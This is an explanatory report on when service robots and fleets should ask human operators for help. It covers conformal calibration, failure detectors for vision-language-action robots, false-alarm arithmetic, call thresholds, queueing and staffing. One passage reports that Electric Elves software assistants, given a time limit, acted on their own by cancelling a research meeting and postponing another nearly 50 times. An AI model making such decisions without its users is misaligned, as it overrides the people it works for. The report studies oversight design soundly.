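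In the kitchen, the robot had the correct plan in 87 percent of trials but completed the task in only 76 percent, below the target of 85 percent. The difference came from failures in carrying out the plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover because it applies only to the choice of step. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects in the scene, that the robot can physically do what it has chosen, and that the person answers correctly, which a tired operator with forty robots may not do.

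The assumption that new situations come from the same population as the calibration situations is harder to satisfy. Suppose a hotel calibrates its robots on 400 ordinary weekday situations and then hosts a wedding. The new situations are more confusing, so more of their scores exceed the 341st, and the correct option drops out of the set more than 15 percent of the time. Because the robot keeps using the old cut-off, its success rate falls, with no check in the calculation to detect the change.

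Even if conditions stay the same, the 85 percent guarantee applies only to the average. A robot could choose correctly in 95 percent of the easiest five-sixths of its work and only 35 percent of the hardest sixth, and still meet the guarantee. Crossings and lift doorways might well be in that hardest sixth, so a company would be unwise to replace its list of dangerous places with a single calibrated cut-off.

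### Detectors for learned robot policies

KnowNo needs a short list of options, which many newer robots never produce. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs movements. It can start a task well and then go wrong halfway through, for instance by missing an object it was supposed to grasp. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the robot as it works and continually update a failure score. Most tests so far have used tabletop robot arms.

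The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network that reads the VLA's internal activity. The idea came from a plot of that activity, in which failing runs landed in the same region whatever the task. A detector trained on failures at some tasks might therefore recognise failures at others. It would need to work on new tasks because VLAs that succeed at 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks succeed at only 30 to 60 percent of new ones.

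The alarm threshold again comes from conformal prediction, but here it changes over the course of the task. The researchers recorded the failure score throughout many successful runs, then set a threshold curve high enough that only a chosen share of successful runs would ever cross it. The alarm goes off when a new run's score crosses the curve. This limits false alarms when conditions match those of the recorded runs, but it does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

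In simulation, *SAFE* compared two versions of the detector with other methods on three VLA models. Given one failed run and one successful run, the detectors scored the failed run higher about 82 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 77 to 78 percent on unfamiliar ones, where the best competing method reached 74 percent. *SAFE* also tested the detectors on 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. One version did best there, and the other came close to the best competing method. In simulation, some alarms came before a human annotator would have stepped in. In the real-robot examples, though, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late can still help an operator find the problem sooner, but it cannot prevent the object from being dropped.

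Collecting examples of failure is slow and sometimes destructive, so Xu and colleagues trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successes and treated behavior that differed from them as a sign of failure. They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. Both figures overstate the accuracy a company could expect, because they use the best of several scoring methods in each test, and a company would have to choose one in advance.

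FAIL-Detect worked less well when the researchers changed the scene. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained on white and grey ones. With thresholds set using runs in normal conditions, some versions of the detector flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set using successful runs in the changed scene worked better, but a company seldom has such runs beforehand. The researchers note that many of the flagged successes were slow and jerky, so some of those alarms may have been reasonable.

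In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried more systematically to prepare a detector for change. They added clutter to the scene or reworded the instructions, ran the robot again, and used the new runs to train and calibrate a detector like the one in *SAFE*. The new detector separated failures from successes better than the original in all four comparisons, two in simulation and two on a real arm.

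Even the improved detector did not always beat a rule that declares every run a failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. For one VLA on the real arm, the original detector scored 0.41 and the improved one 0.54, but the rule would have scored 0.73. For the other VLA, the improved detector scored 0.81 and the rule 0.77. The rule scores well because more than half the runs failed, and it would be useless in a fleet where nearly every task succeeds. Still, the comparison shows how weak a detector can be on a real robot in unfamiliar surroundings.

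### Catching a failure before it happens

The detectors so far learn mainly what a failed run looks like, and much of a failed run comes after the mistake. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores failure at each moment and compares the time of the alarm with the true start of the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training its detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure. The study used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. Google's Gemini model marked the failure times from video, so the timing results depend partly on the accuracy of those labels.

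The table shows the percentage of failures that each detector caught by the moment of failure, averaged over settings that produced false alarms in 0 to 40 percent of successful runs. The *SAFE* column is for the version with a memory of earlier moments.

| Unfamiliar element | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unfamiliar tasks | *SAFE*, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, simulated | 68 | 40 | 40 |
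| New combinations of known elements, simulated | 67 | 47 | 41 |
| New skills, simulated | 68 | 39 | 30 |
| New tasks, real arm | 48 | 26 | 25 |

Training on the run-up to failure helped most with new skills in simulation, but the gain nearly vanished on the real arm. An alarm that went off at random would average at most 20 percent on this measure, so 26 percent is a weak result for unfamiliar tasks. Most service robots repeat a few tasks many thousands of times, so the results for familiar tasks may be closer to what a delivery fleet could expect, although the fleet's surroundings change more than those in a laboratory. *SAFE* does not show whether a detector trained on one kind of robot works on another.

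Podolinsky and colleagues also improved the guarantee. Their calibration sets a maximum for false alarms and a minimum for early detections. If no threshold satisfies both, it returns none, so engineers can learn before deployment that a detector cannot meet a requirement. No threshold satisfied both in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the target.

On familiar tasks, whenever the calibration returned a threshold, that threshold met both limits. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of the runs that returned a threshold, compared with at most 21 percent for two older methods.

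### Why most calls can be needless even with a good detector

Suppose a fleet carries out 10,000 tasks and 1 percent of them need help. Its detector, far better than any of those above, catches 95 percent of the tasks that need help and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest.

| | Needs help | Does not need help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot calls | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Robot does not call | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
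| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the calls (95 of 293) are needed. The other 198 are false alarms, because the 2 percent false-alarm rate applies to the 9,900 tasks the robots can finish alone, while the 95 percent detection rate applies to only the 100 tasks where they need help. At 90 seconds a call, the operator spends about five hours on false alarms.

By Bayes' rule, the share of calls that are needed is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of tasks that need help, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of the other tasks that it wrongly flags. Catching every failure instead of 95 percent would raise the share of needed calls only from 32 to 34 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 49 percent. An engineer with limited time should therefore usually work on false alarms first, unless the five missed failures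 are dangerous.

The share of needless calls rises as robots improve. If only one task in a thousand needed help and the detector stayed the same, the fleet would make about 209 calls, and about 95 percent of them would be needless. The robots would need help a tenth as often, but the operator would get only 29 percent fewer calls. A company that upgrades its navigation software without recalibrating the detector may therefore save less work than it expects.

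By the same arithmetic, published results look better than they would in service. Podolinsky and colleagues use the formula to show that at least 58 to 71 percent of VLA-TuG's alarms should be genuine, but the share is that high only because failures were common in their data. If 1 percent of tasks failed, about 6 percent of the alarms from a detector with a 15 percent false-alarm rate would be genuine, even if it caught every failure.

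Frequent checking makes false alarms harder to limit. VLA-TuG scores the robot every 0.4 seconds in simulation, and at that rate a ten-minute delivery involves 1,500 checks. If the checks were independent, keeping false alarms to 2 percent of deliveries would require a rate of about one false alarm per 75,000 checks. The real requirement is looser because successive checks are closely related, but the chance of a false alarm still grows over a run, which is why *SAFE* and FAIL-Detect calibrate their thresholds on whole runs.

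After an alarm, a robot could first back up and try again, and call for help only if the alarm persisted. VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which could help a robot choose between retrying, stopping and calling. In demonstrations, the researchers paused a robot when an alarm went off, nudged its arm towards the target and let it resume successfully. They did not measure how often this works. The acceptable share of needless calls depends on how serious a missed call would be, and missing one is much more serious at a road crossing than in a corridor.

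### The robot that is confident and wrong

All of these methods look for signs of trouble, but a robot can be wrong without showing any. The copies in an ensemble may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same examples. KnowNo does not call for help if the language model gives nearly all its probability to one wrong option, and an error rate of 15 percent allows many such cases. A timer also misses a robot driving quickly in the wrong direction along a valid route, because the robot appears to be making progress.

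Waymo's cars may have done something like this on Californian freeways. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways after three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another had apparently tried to get round a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

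Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove into a construction zone in May, told ABC7 Los Angeles that the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

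Neither the department's stated reasons nor the recall reports establish whether any of the cars asked for help. One passenger's recollection that a car sped up suggests its software had not registered a serious problem, but does not prove it. A car may have made no call, called too late, or called and received bad advice, and each fault has a different remedy. The freeway cases are therefore at most probable examples of missed calls. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo's November recall concerned cars that might enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The company was still developing a fix.

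A pavement robot's software could misread a line of cones in the same way. The robot would do far less damage by driving through them, but a company with hundreds of robots and a few operators might not notice the error for some time.

*SAFE* includes a clearer case in simulation. Two of the VLA models failed to grasp an object but went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper, as if the grasp had worked. The detector still raised the alarm. Its training on past failures had given it a separate way to judge the run.

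Simple physical checks can do the same job. A sensor in the gripper can confirm that it is holding something, and a scale in a delivery robot's compartment can confirm that the customer has taken the food. The CoBots' ceiling markers showed when a robot was on the wrong floor, even if the corridor matched the map. For roadworks, a list of closures from the highway authority, updated every few minutes, could force a car to stop or reroute regardless of what its cameras detect. Each check catches only the error it was designed for, so engineers still have to work out in advance where a confident mistake would do the most harm.

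## When is a call worth the operator's time?

Whether a robot should call depends on how likely it is to fail, how serious the failure would be, how much of the operator's time the help would take, and how long the robot would have to wait for it. Even when the chance of failure is known to be exactly 3 percent, a call is worth the operator's time if the robot might roll into traffic, but may not be if it might only bump a laundry trolley.

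### The threshold formula

Let p be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on alone, and C the cost of that failure. Carrying on alone then costs pC on average. Calling costs h for the operator's time, plus w for each minute of an expected wait of W minutes. Help does not always work, so there is still a chance q of failure, which adds qC. Calling is cheaper when

pC > h + wW + qC.

Dividing by C gives the threshold:

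p > q + (h + wW)/C.

Suppose a failure costs $200, the operator's time costs $0.50 per call (90 seconds at $20 an hour), each minute of waiting costs $0.20, and 1 percent of attempts fail even with help. With a one-minute wait, a call costs $0.70, or 0.35 percent of $200. Help doesn't prevent that 1 percent of failures, so a robot should call only if its chance of failing alone is above 1.35 percent. With a 30-minute wait, a call costs $6.50 and the threshold rises to 4.25 percent. A robot with a 3 percent chance of failing alone should therefore call if the wait is shorter than 17.5 minutes and carry on alone if it is longer.

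The effect of the wait depends heavily on the cost of failure:

| Cost of failure | Threshold, 1-minute wait | Threshold, 30-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (a porter has to free the robot) | 8% | 66% |
| $200 | 1.35% | 4.25% |
| $20,000 (somebody is hurt) | 1.00% | 1.03% |

A long queue is a good reason for a robot to try to get past a chair in a corridor without help, but almost no reason for it to try a road crossing without help. A company that sets one threshold for all places will therefore set it wrong for one of these two cases. In the last row, the threshold is nearly equal to q, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the operator would do better than the robot.

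### Why one robot cannot set its own threshold

How long a robot waits for help depends on how often the other robots call. An operator who is busy half the time can answer quickly, so each robot's software might reasonably use the 1.35 percent threshold. But if that low threshold doubles the number of calls, the operator has no spare time left, and the wait grows beyond the one minute assumed in the calculation. Engineers therefore need a threshold that results in the same wait used to calculate it, which they can find with the queueing formulas that relate calls to waits.

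Even then, robots will call too often if the calculation includes only their own costs. Suppose a robot faces a 15-minute wait, which gives a threshold of 2.75 percent. If ten more robots call before the queue clears, its 90-second call makes each of them wait 90 seconds longer, at a total cost of $3. Including that cost raises the threshold to 4.25 percent. The robot cannot calculate this from its own sensor data, so the fleet's software has to set the threshold.

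*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) makes a similar comparison for social media, where software decides which posts to send to human reviewers. Its rule sends a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the delay that reviewing it would cause other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. Fixed thresholds overload reviewers in busy periods and leave them underused in quiet ones. In simulations, the new rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

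### Where the formula misleads

The formula counts every minute of waiting as the same 20-cent cost. But if a robot waits halfway across a road, a driver may hit it before an operator answers. The robot would often do better to back up to the kerb and call from there, an option the formula leaves out.

Counting the effects on bystanders can raise or lower the threshold. If a stopped robot blocks a pavement, it can delay a wheelchair user at no loss to the company. Counting that person's time raises w, which raises the threshold and makes the robot more likely to continue without asking. Counting the injury it might cause by continuing raises C, which lowers the threshold. A company that thinks it wrong to weigh injuries against delays at all can instead keep a list of places where the robot must always ask.

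The formula also needs a better estimate of p than current software may provide. *VLAConf* (2026) describes a way to estimate how likely a robot arm is to complete its task. In simulation, estimates made before the arm moved differed from the actual success rate by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and estimates made during the task differed by 5 to 12 points. Even the smallest of these errors is larger than the 2.9-point gap between the two thresholds in the $200 example. The simulated arms failed in roughly 9 to 22 percent of attempts, so the errors may be smaller in a fleet that seldom fails, but they would also be harder to check. In 1,000 runs with a true failure rate of 1 percent, chance could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16 failures.

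### Interrupting people who may not answer

The calculation predates robot fleets. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email the user had opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If an unwanted offer of help does harm I and a wanted one brings benefit B, the program should act when that chance exceeds I/(I + B). If I is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 20 percent.

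LookOut could also ask the user, so it had two thresholds. Below the lower one it did nothing, above the upper one it opened the calendar, and in between it asked. A delivery robot could similarly carry on at low risk, call at moderate risk and turn back at high risk. Horvitz also pointed out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold should rise. Engineers apply the same argument when they make robots call less often while operators are busy.

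LookOut dropped a question if the user ignored it, but a robot in a doorway still has to do something when its operator doesn't answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) studied this problem with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version asked its user whether he would attend a meeting and then waited indefinitely for an answer while his colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another postponed a meeting nearly 50 times, five minutes at a time.

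A fixed time limit failed partly because users took about five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld computer. Scerri and colleagues therefore had the software plan a sequence of steps, such as asking, delaying the meeting, asking again and finally deciding for itself. They proved that the software should eventually take back control of a decision if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own.

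A robot deciding whether to keep waiting should ignore the time it has already waited. In the $200 example, the robot with a 3 percent risk should give up on the operator if the remaining wait exceeds 17.5 minutes, whether it has waited one minute or twenty. A robot can also do the equivalent of delaying the meeting by pulling in beside a wall, where waiting costs less. Scerri and colleagues found that such delays are most useful when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low.

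Bystanders can also refuse. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimated how likely its human partner was to help. After two consecutive refusals, the estimate fell to 5 percent. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 percent. A robot keeps pestering people if its estimate is too high, and attempts things it does badly if the estimate is too low.

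In sliding autonomy, also called adjustable autonomy, control passes back and forth between robot and operator during a task. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier systems that weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each request, modelled individual operators, or used software to filter requests before they reached the operator. Most of this work treated the robots' abilities as fixed. In a fleet that learns from its operators, a call also produces training data that may prevent later calls, so the formula undervalues help with common problems.

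### Fixed thresholds, moving thresholds and budgets

A fixed threshold is easy to inspect, and engineers can choose it to meet a target. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict how far a robot arm's next action will differ from an expert's. The arm asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold. The researchers try many thresholds on practice tasks, keep those that pass a statistical test for an acceptable failure rate, and choose the one that leads to the fewest requests. They have to try each one because a higher threshold does not always mean fewer requests. An arm that acts alone for longer can get into situations where it needs more help.

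Suppose engineers using this method want a failure rate of at most 10 percent, try 20 thresholds on 200 tasks each, and accept a 10 percent chance of approving a threshold that misses the target. A threshold then passes only if the robot fails at most nine times, or 4.5 percent, so the robot will usually call more often than the target requires. In simulation, the method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same robots without help, and met its target in most settings. But the expert answered at once, so these results do not show what happens when calls wait in a queue.

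Engineers can also limit how long a robot tries before it calls. In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a robot first retries, then asks another robot for help, then has the fleet reassign its task, and only then calls a person. Each step has a maximum time and number of attempts, and the robot cannot skip a step. This saves operators work when a robot is stuck in a warehouse aisle, but a robot stuck on a crossing should be able to call a person immediately.

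A moving threshold changes with the number of available operators. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, mention that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the point at which its customer-service software passes a case to a person. In a robot fleet, this prevents some overload, but the same robot may behave differently at the same corner on Monday and Friday, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Robots that react to the same wait estimate may also all stop calling at once, then all start again when the queue clears.

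A budget fixes the number of calls instead, for example at 20 an hour, so the company knows how many people to schedule. But if snow causes 20 calls in the first 20 minutes, a strict budget would block the next one, however dangerous the situation.

*VLAConf* shows how much choosing which attempts get help can improve success rates. In 300 simulated attempts at ten tasks, an expert controller could briefly take over once per attempt. When the 10 percent of attempts that got help were chosen by estimated risk, 94.7 percent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 89.7 percent when 9 percent got help at random. That is about 15 more successes from some 30 interventions. But the researchers had first run the attempts without help and ranked them by risk, whereas a working fleet has to decide whether to call an operator before it knows how risky later attempts will be.

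Robots can also call before they get stuck, so that they keep doing useful work while they wait for an operator. Wang and colleagues show this benefit for software agents sharing one person. A robot moving at 4 km/h covers 200 metres in three minutes. If another robot has reported a blocked pavement 200 metres ahead and the queue is four minutes long, calling immediately cuts the time the robot stands still from four minutes to one. Some obstacles will clear before the robot arrives, so calling early also leads to more needless calls unless the software can withdraw them.

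### Experiments that changed when robots call

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested this with twenty people. Each supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking objects the robot had detected. In one session, the robot gave no alerts. In another, it followed fixed rules and gave an alert after moving less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or finding no new ground in 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy decided when to give an alert, based on the robot's recent progress and past records of when human help had worked.

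| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy gave 37 percent fewer alerts, and the robot explored 14 percent more ground. Multiplying the averages suggests that alerts that didn't lead to useful help fell from about nine per session to four, while useful ones fell only from eight to seven. Alerts lowered workload, as measured by the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire, even under the fixed rules, probably because people no longer had to watch the robot all the time. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly.

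The learned policy did better partly because it had better information. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues tried fixed cut-offs on two learned predictions: how much progress the robot would make alone and how much help would achieve. These cut-offs achieved nearly 60 percent of the learned policy's gain in area over the simple rules. A company could get much of the benefit from a fixed threshold if it takes into account whether help is likely to work. The study had one robot per operator, so it did not test what happens when several robots compete for an operator's attention.

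Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated that competition using 33,079 transport requests from a German hospital. Their two robots needed people to load and receive every delivery, so each trip created calls even when nothing went wrong. One dispatch rule ignored the time robots would spend waiting for staff, which is like leaving wW out of the formula. Where porters did all the loading and receiving, this rule gave the robots mostly urgent specimens when the porters were busy, and 96 percent of those deliveries were late. A rule that forecast the staff's work did better with the same number of trips.

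Even under the better rule, robots often called busy people. Where robots relied on porters, 46 percent of their trips began when no porter was free. Siwek and Świetlicka then let a robot start only if idle staff could serve it at both ends of the trip. Calls fell from 6.5 to 3.6 a day, and the robots' total waiting time fell from 36 to 15.5 minutes. Deliveries were less late on average, though still slightly later than with porters alone. Most of the improvement came from using the robots less, and the staff time the robots saved fell from 12 to 6.5 minutes a day.

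Leaving the decision to a general-purpose AI model gives much less control. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, asked for help in 27 percent of simulated attempts at seven tasks. Its smaller version asked in 2 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B never asked. On a fruit-cutting task, GPT-4o made 168 calls in 100 attempts, and nearly half were repeats within the same attempt. An engineer who uses the formula should therefore set h to cover the whole incident, including any repeat calls.

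### Should robots call less when staff are busy?

Raising the threshold for calls in busy periods keeps minor calls from delaying more serious ones already in the queue, including those from robots blocking a doorway or pavement. After a power cut in San Francisco set off a surge of confirmation requests from its cars, Waymo revised when they ask.

The objection is that a company can then make its robots take more risks by cutting a shift. Suppose a fleet faces 1,000 situations a month with an average failure risk of 2.5 percent, and the other costs are the same as in the $200 example.

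| Choice | Calls and waiting | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, one-minute wait | $700 | 10, costing $2,000 | $2,700 |
| Call, 30-minute wait | $6,500 | 10, costing $2,000 | $8,500 |
| Carry on alone | $0 | 25, costing $5,000 | $5,000 |

When the wait for an operator is 30 minutes, it is cheaper for robots to carry on alone than to call, even though this causes 15 more failures. Short waits would save a further $2,300, enough to pay for 115 operator-hours. The formula treats the wait as fixed, so a company that only adjusts thresholds may never notice that it should hire another operator.

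A LookOut user who raised the threshold had fewer interruptions but also missed the help. When a robot company raises it, the company saves wages, while pedestrians may suffer some of the harm from the extra failures. If C includes their injuries in full, staffing barely affects dangerous decisions under the formula, as the $20,000 row showed. If C covers only repairs and refunds, a staff shortage can lead robots to attempt crossings they should not attempt alone.

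A sensible compromise would let the threshold rise freely where failure only causes delay, but cap it wherever somebody could be hurt. Electric Elves had a similar safeguard that let users forbid particular actions regardless of the software's calculations. Once the threshold reaches the cap, a robot should wait in a safe place however long the queue is, and the fleet should accept fewer new jobs until the queue clears. Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital could do this easily because a porter could carry whatever the robot did not. A food-delivery company would have to turn away orders at dinner time, when it is likely to be short of operators.

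## How many robots can one person serve before waits grow?

The wait in the threshold formula depends on how many robots share an operator and how much help each one needs. Roboticists first estimated how many robots one person could serve by comparing how long a robot can work alone with how long a person needs to fix its problem. That comparison leaves out queues, so later staffing models use formulas from call centres.

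### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two into a formula for fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot works for 60 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out is 31. During the hour that the first robot works alone, the operator can help 30 others for two minutes each.

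Both inputs are hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Users who distrust a robot also step in before it needs them. Interaction time tends to rise with fleet size because the operator has more to remember, so the formula overestimates how many robots one person can serve if interaction time was measured with a single robot.

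Interaction time is mostly thinking, which nobody can time directly. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how many robots a person could operate and how long each stayed active, then calculated interaction time from the fan-out formula.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time a vehicle spends waiting before anyone helps it:

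fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes the time a vehicle queues while the operator deals with another one, and the time it waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. The researchers counted the time an operator needs to reorient after switching vehicles as interaction time, because they could not tell from mouse clicks when reorientation ended.

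In a test of the correction, twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Adding the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent in the harder session, depending on which planning software the operator used. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. The 36 percent drop came with the most automated software, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

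The percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software. Delivery robots should also lose less time to unnoticed problems than the drones did, because they stop and call for help, while the drone operators often had to spot trouble themselves. But a robot whose call is missed loses time just as an unnoticed drone does, and neither formula accounts for this unless someone measures how long such robots stand idle.

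### One operator and a queue

Suppose 20 robots each call once an hour and a call takes two minutes on average. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, a utilisation of two-thirds. Under the usual assumptions, the average wait before the operator answers is

wait = call length × utilisation / (1 − utilisation),

which here is 2 × (2/3) / (1/3), or 4 minutes. With 25 robots, utilisation rises to five-sixths and the wait to 10 minutes. A quarter more robots makes the wait two and a half times as long, because the operator clears backlogs in idle time, and idle time has halved from 20 minutes an hour to 10.

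Waits also vary widely around the average. With 20 robots, the operator answers a third of calls immediately, but about one call in eight waits more than ten minutes.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random, so one call doesn't make another more likely to follow soon after. It also assumes that call lengths vary in a particular way, with many short calls and a few long ones. A company cannot predict its waits from its average call length alone, because waits also depend on how much the lengths vary. If every call took exactly two minutes, the average wait would fall from 4 minutes to 2. If 95 percent of calls took one minute and the rest took 21, the average call would still be two minutes long, but the average wait would rise to 11.5 minutes.

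The third assumption is that the fleet is so large that calls keep coming at the same rate no matter how many robots are already waiting. In a small fleet, calls slow down as more robots wait, because a stopped robot makes no new calls. The table compares the two cases, with each robot in the small fleet calling once per hour of work on average.

| Robots per operator | Wait, large-fleet formula | Wait, small fleet | Robots stopped at any moment, small fleet |
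|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 min | 0.8 min | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4 min | 2.5 min | 1.4 |
| 25 | 10 min | 4.3 min | 2.4 |
| 28 | 28 min | 5.8 min | 3.2 |
| 31 | grows without limit | 7.9 min | 4.4 |

The small-fleet column is the better guide for one operator with 20 or 30 robots, but the queue stays short only because more of the robots are standing still. The last row shows the fan-out of 31 from the original formula. One operator could run that many robots without waits only if their calls never overlapped.

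The corrected formula errs in the opposite direction when waits come from a queue, making fan-out too low. With 4 minutes of waiting included, it gives a fan-out of 11, but the large-fleet formula gives a 4-minute wait with 20 robots and an operator who is free a third of the time. While one robot queues, the operator is helping another, so adding queueing time to interaction time counts the same minutes twice. The correction makes more sense for unnoticed problems, when the operator's time is lost. In either case, somebody has to measure the waits at one fleet size, and they will be longer in a bigger fleet.

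Small errors in the estimated length of a call greatly change the predicted wait. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites an earlier study in which remote-driving interventions averaged 161 seconds. If each call from the 20 robots took that long instead of two minutes, the operator would be busy 89 percent of the time, and the large-fleet formula would give a wait of about 23 minutes.

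Busy hours cause a similar problem. Suppose a food-delivery fleet makes 10 two-minute calls an hour in the afternoon and 30 at dinner. The dinner calls leave the operator no idle time, so the queue keeps growing until dinner is over. The company needs a second operator at dinner, even though one could handle the average of 20 calls an hour with an expected wait of 4 minutes.

Engineers often leave a margin for this. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which plans a fleet of repair robots for data centres in orbit, recommends at most 60 to 70 percent utilisation until somebody has simulated the queue in detail. At that level, work that would keep 16 to 20 robots constantly busy requires about 23 to 33. Those robots do the repairs themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to human operators, who also work less well when they are busy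 nearly all the time.

### Sharing operators between sites

If five sites each have 20 robots and one operator, the large-fleet formula gives an average wait of about 4 minutes. If the five operators share all 100 robots, the average wait falls to about 24 seconds, although each operator is as busy as before. The wait is shorter because a robot now waits only when all five operators are busy.

The chance of that comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. Let *c* be the number of operators and *a* the average number who are busy, here 5 and 3.33. The chance P that a call has to wait is

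P = X / (X + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

In this example X is 10.3 and the other terms add up to 21.2, so P is about 0.33. The average wait is P divided by the team's spare capacity. Five operators can take 150 calls an hour and receive 100, which leaves spare capacity of 50 calls an hour, so the average wait is 0.33/50 of an hour, or about 24 seconds.

Large teams can also run at a higher utilisation before waits become common. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models doctors answering patients online. In that model, the chance of a delay stays fairly low until utilisation passes about 80 percent, then climbs steeply. A lone operator has no such low-delay range, because the chance that a call finds them busy equals their utilisation.

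A company could use pooling to cut staff instead of shortening waits. Five pooled operators could serve about 138 robots with the same 4-minute wait, compared with 100 if they worked separately. But they would be busy 92 percent of the time, with little time for difficult calls or toilet breaks, so it is usually better to use pooling to shorten waits.

Pooling slows calls when operators don't know the site and have to work out more from the camera. With five operators and 100 robots, if unfamiliarity adds 30 seconds to each call, the pooled wait rises from 24 seconds to nearly two minutes, which is still shorter than the wait with separate operators. At about 40 extra seconds, the time from call to repair is the same whether operators are pooled or separate. At 60 extra seconds, the five operators have no idle time left and the queue never clears. Before pooling its sites, a company should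 measure how much longer calls take when the operator doesn't know the site.

Nobody seems to have settled how large this penalty is. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of one operator handling parallel requests from automated vehicles at roadworks, lists the penalty for switching between vehicles among the open questions. Its interface has a second display for another vehicle's front camera, which could help the operator prepare for the next call.

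In Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital simulation, using the dispatch rule that forecast staff time, 56 percent of robot trips were late when porters who moved around the building had to load and receive the deliveries. Stationing a helper at each of 95 locations reduced this to 33 percent. The comparison favors local helpers because they added 2,280 staffed hours a day to the porters' 496. A hospital would be unlikely to hire that many people just to serve two robots, but it might ask ward staff who are already there to help.

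### Published staffing models

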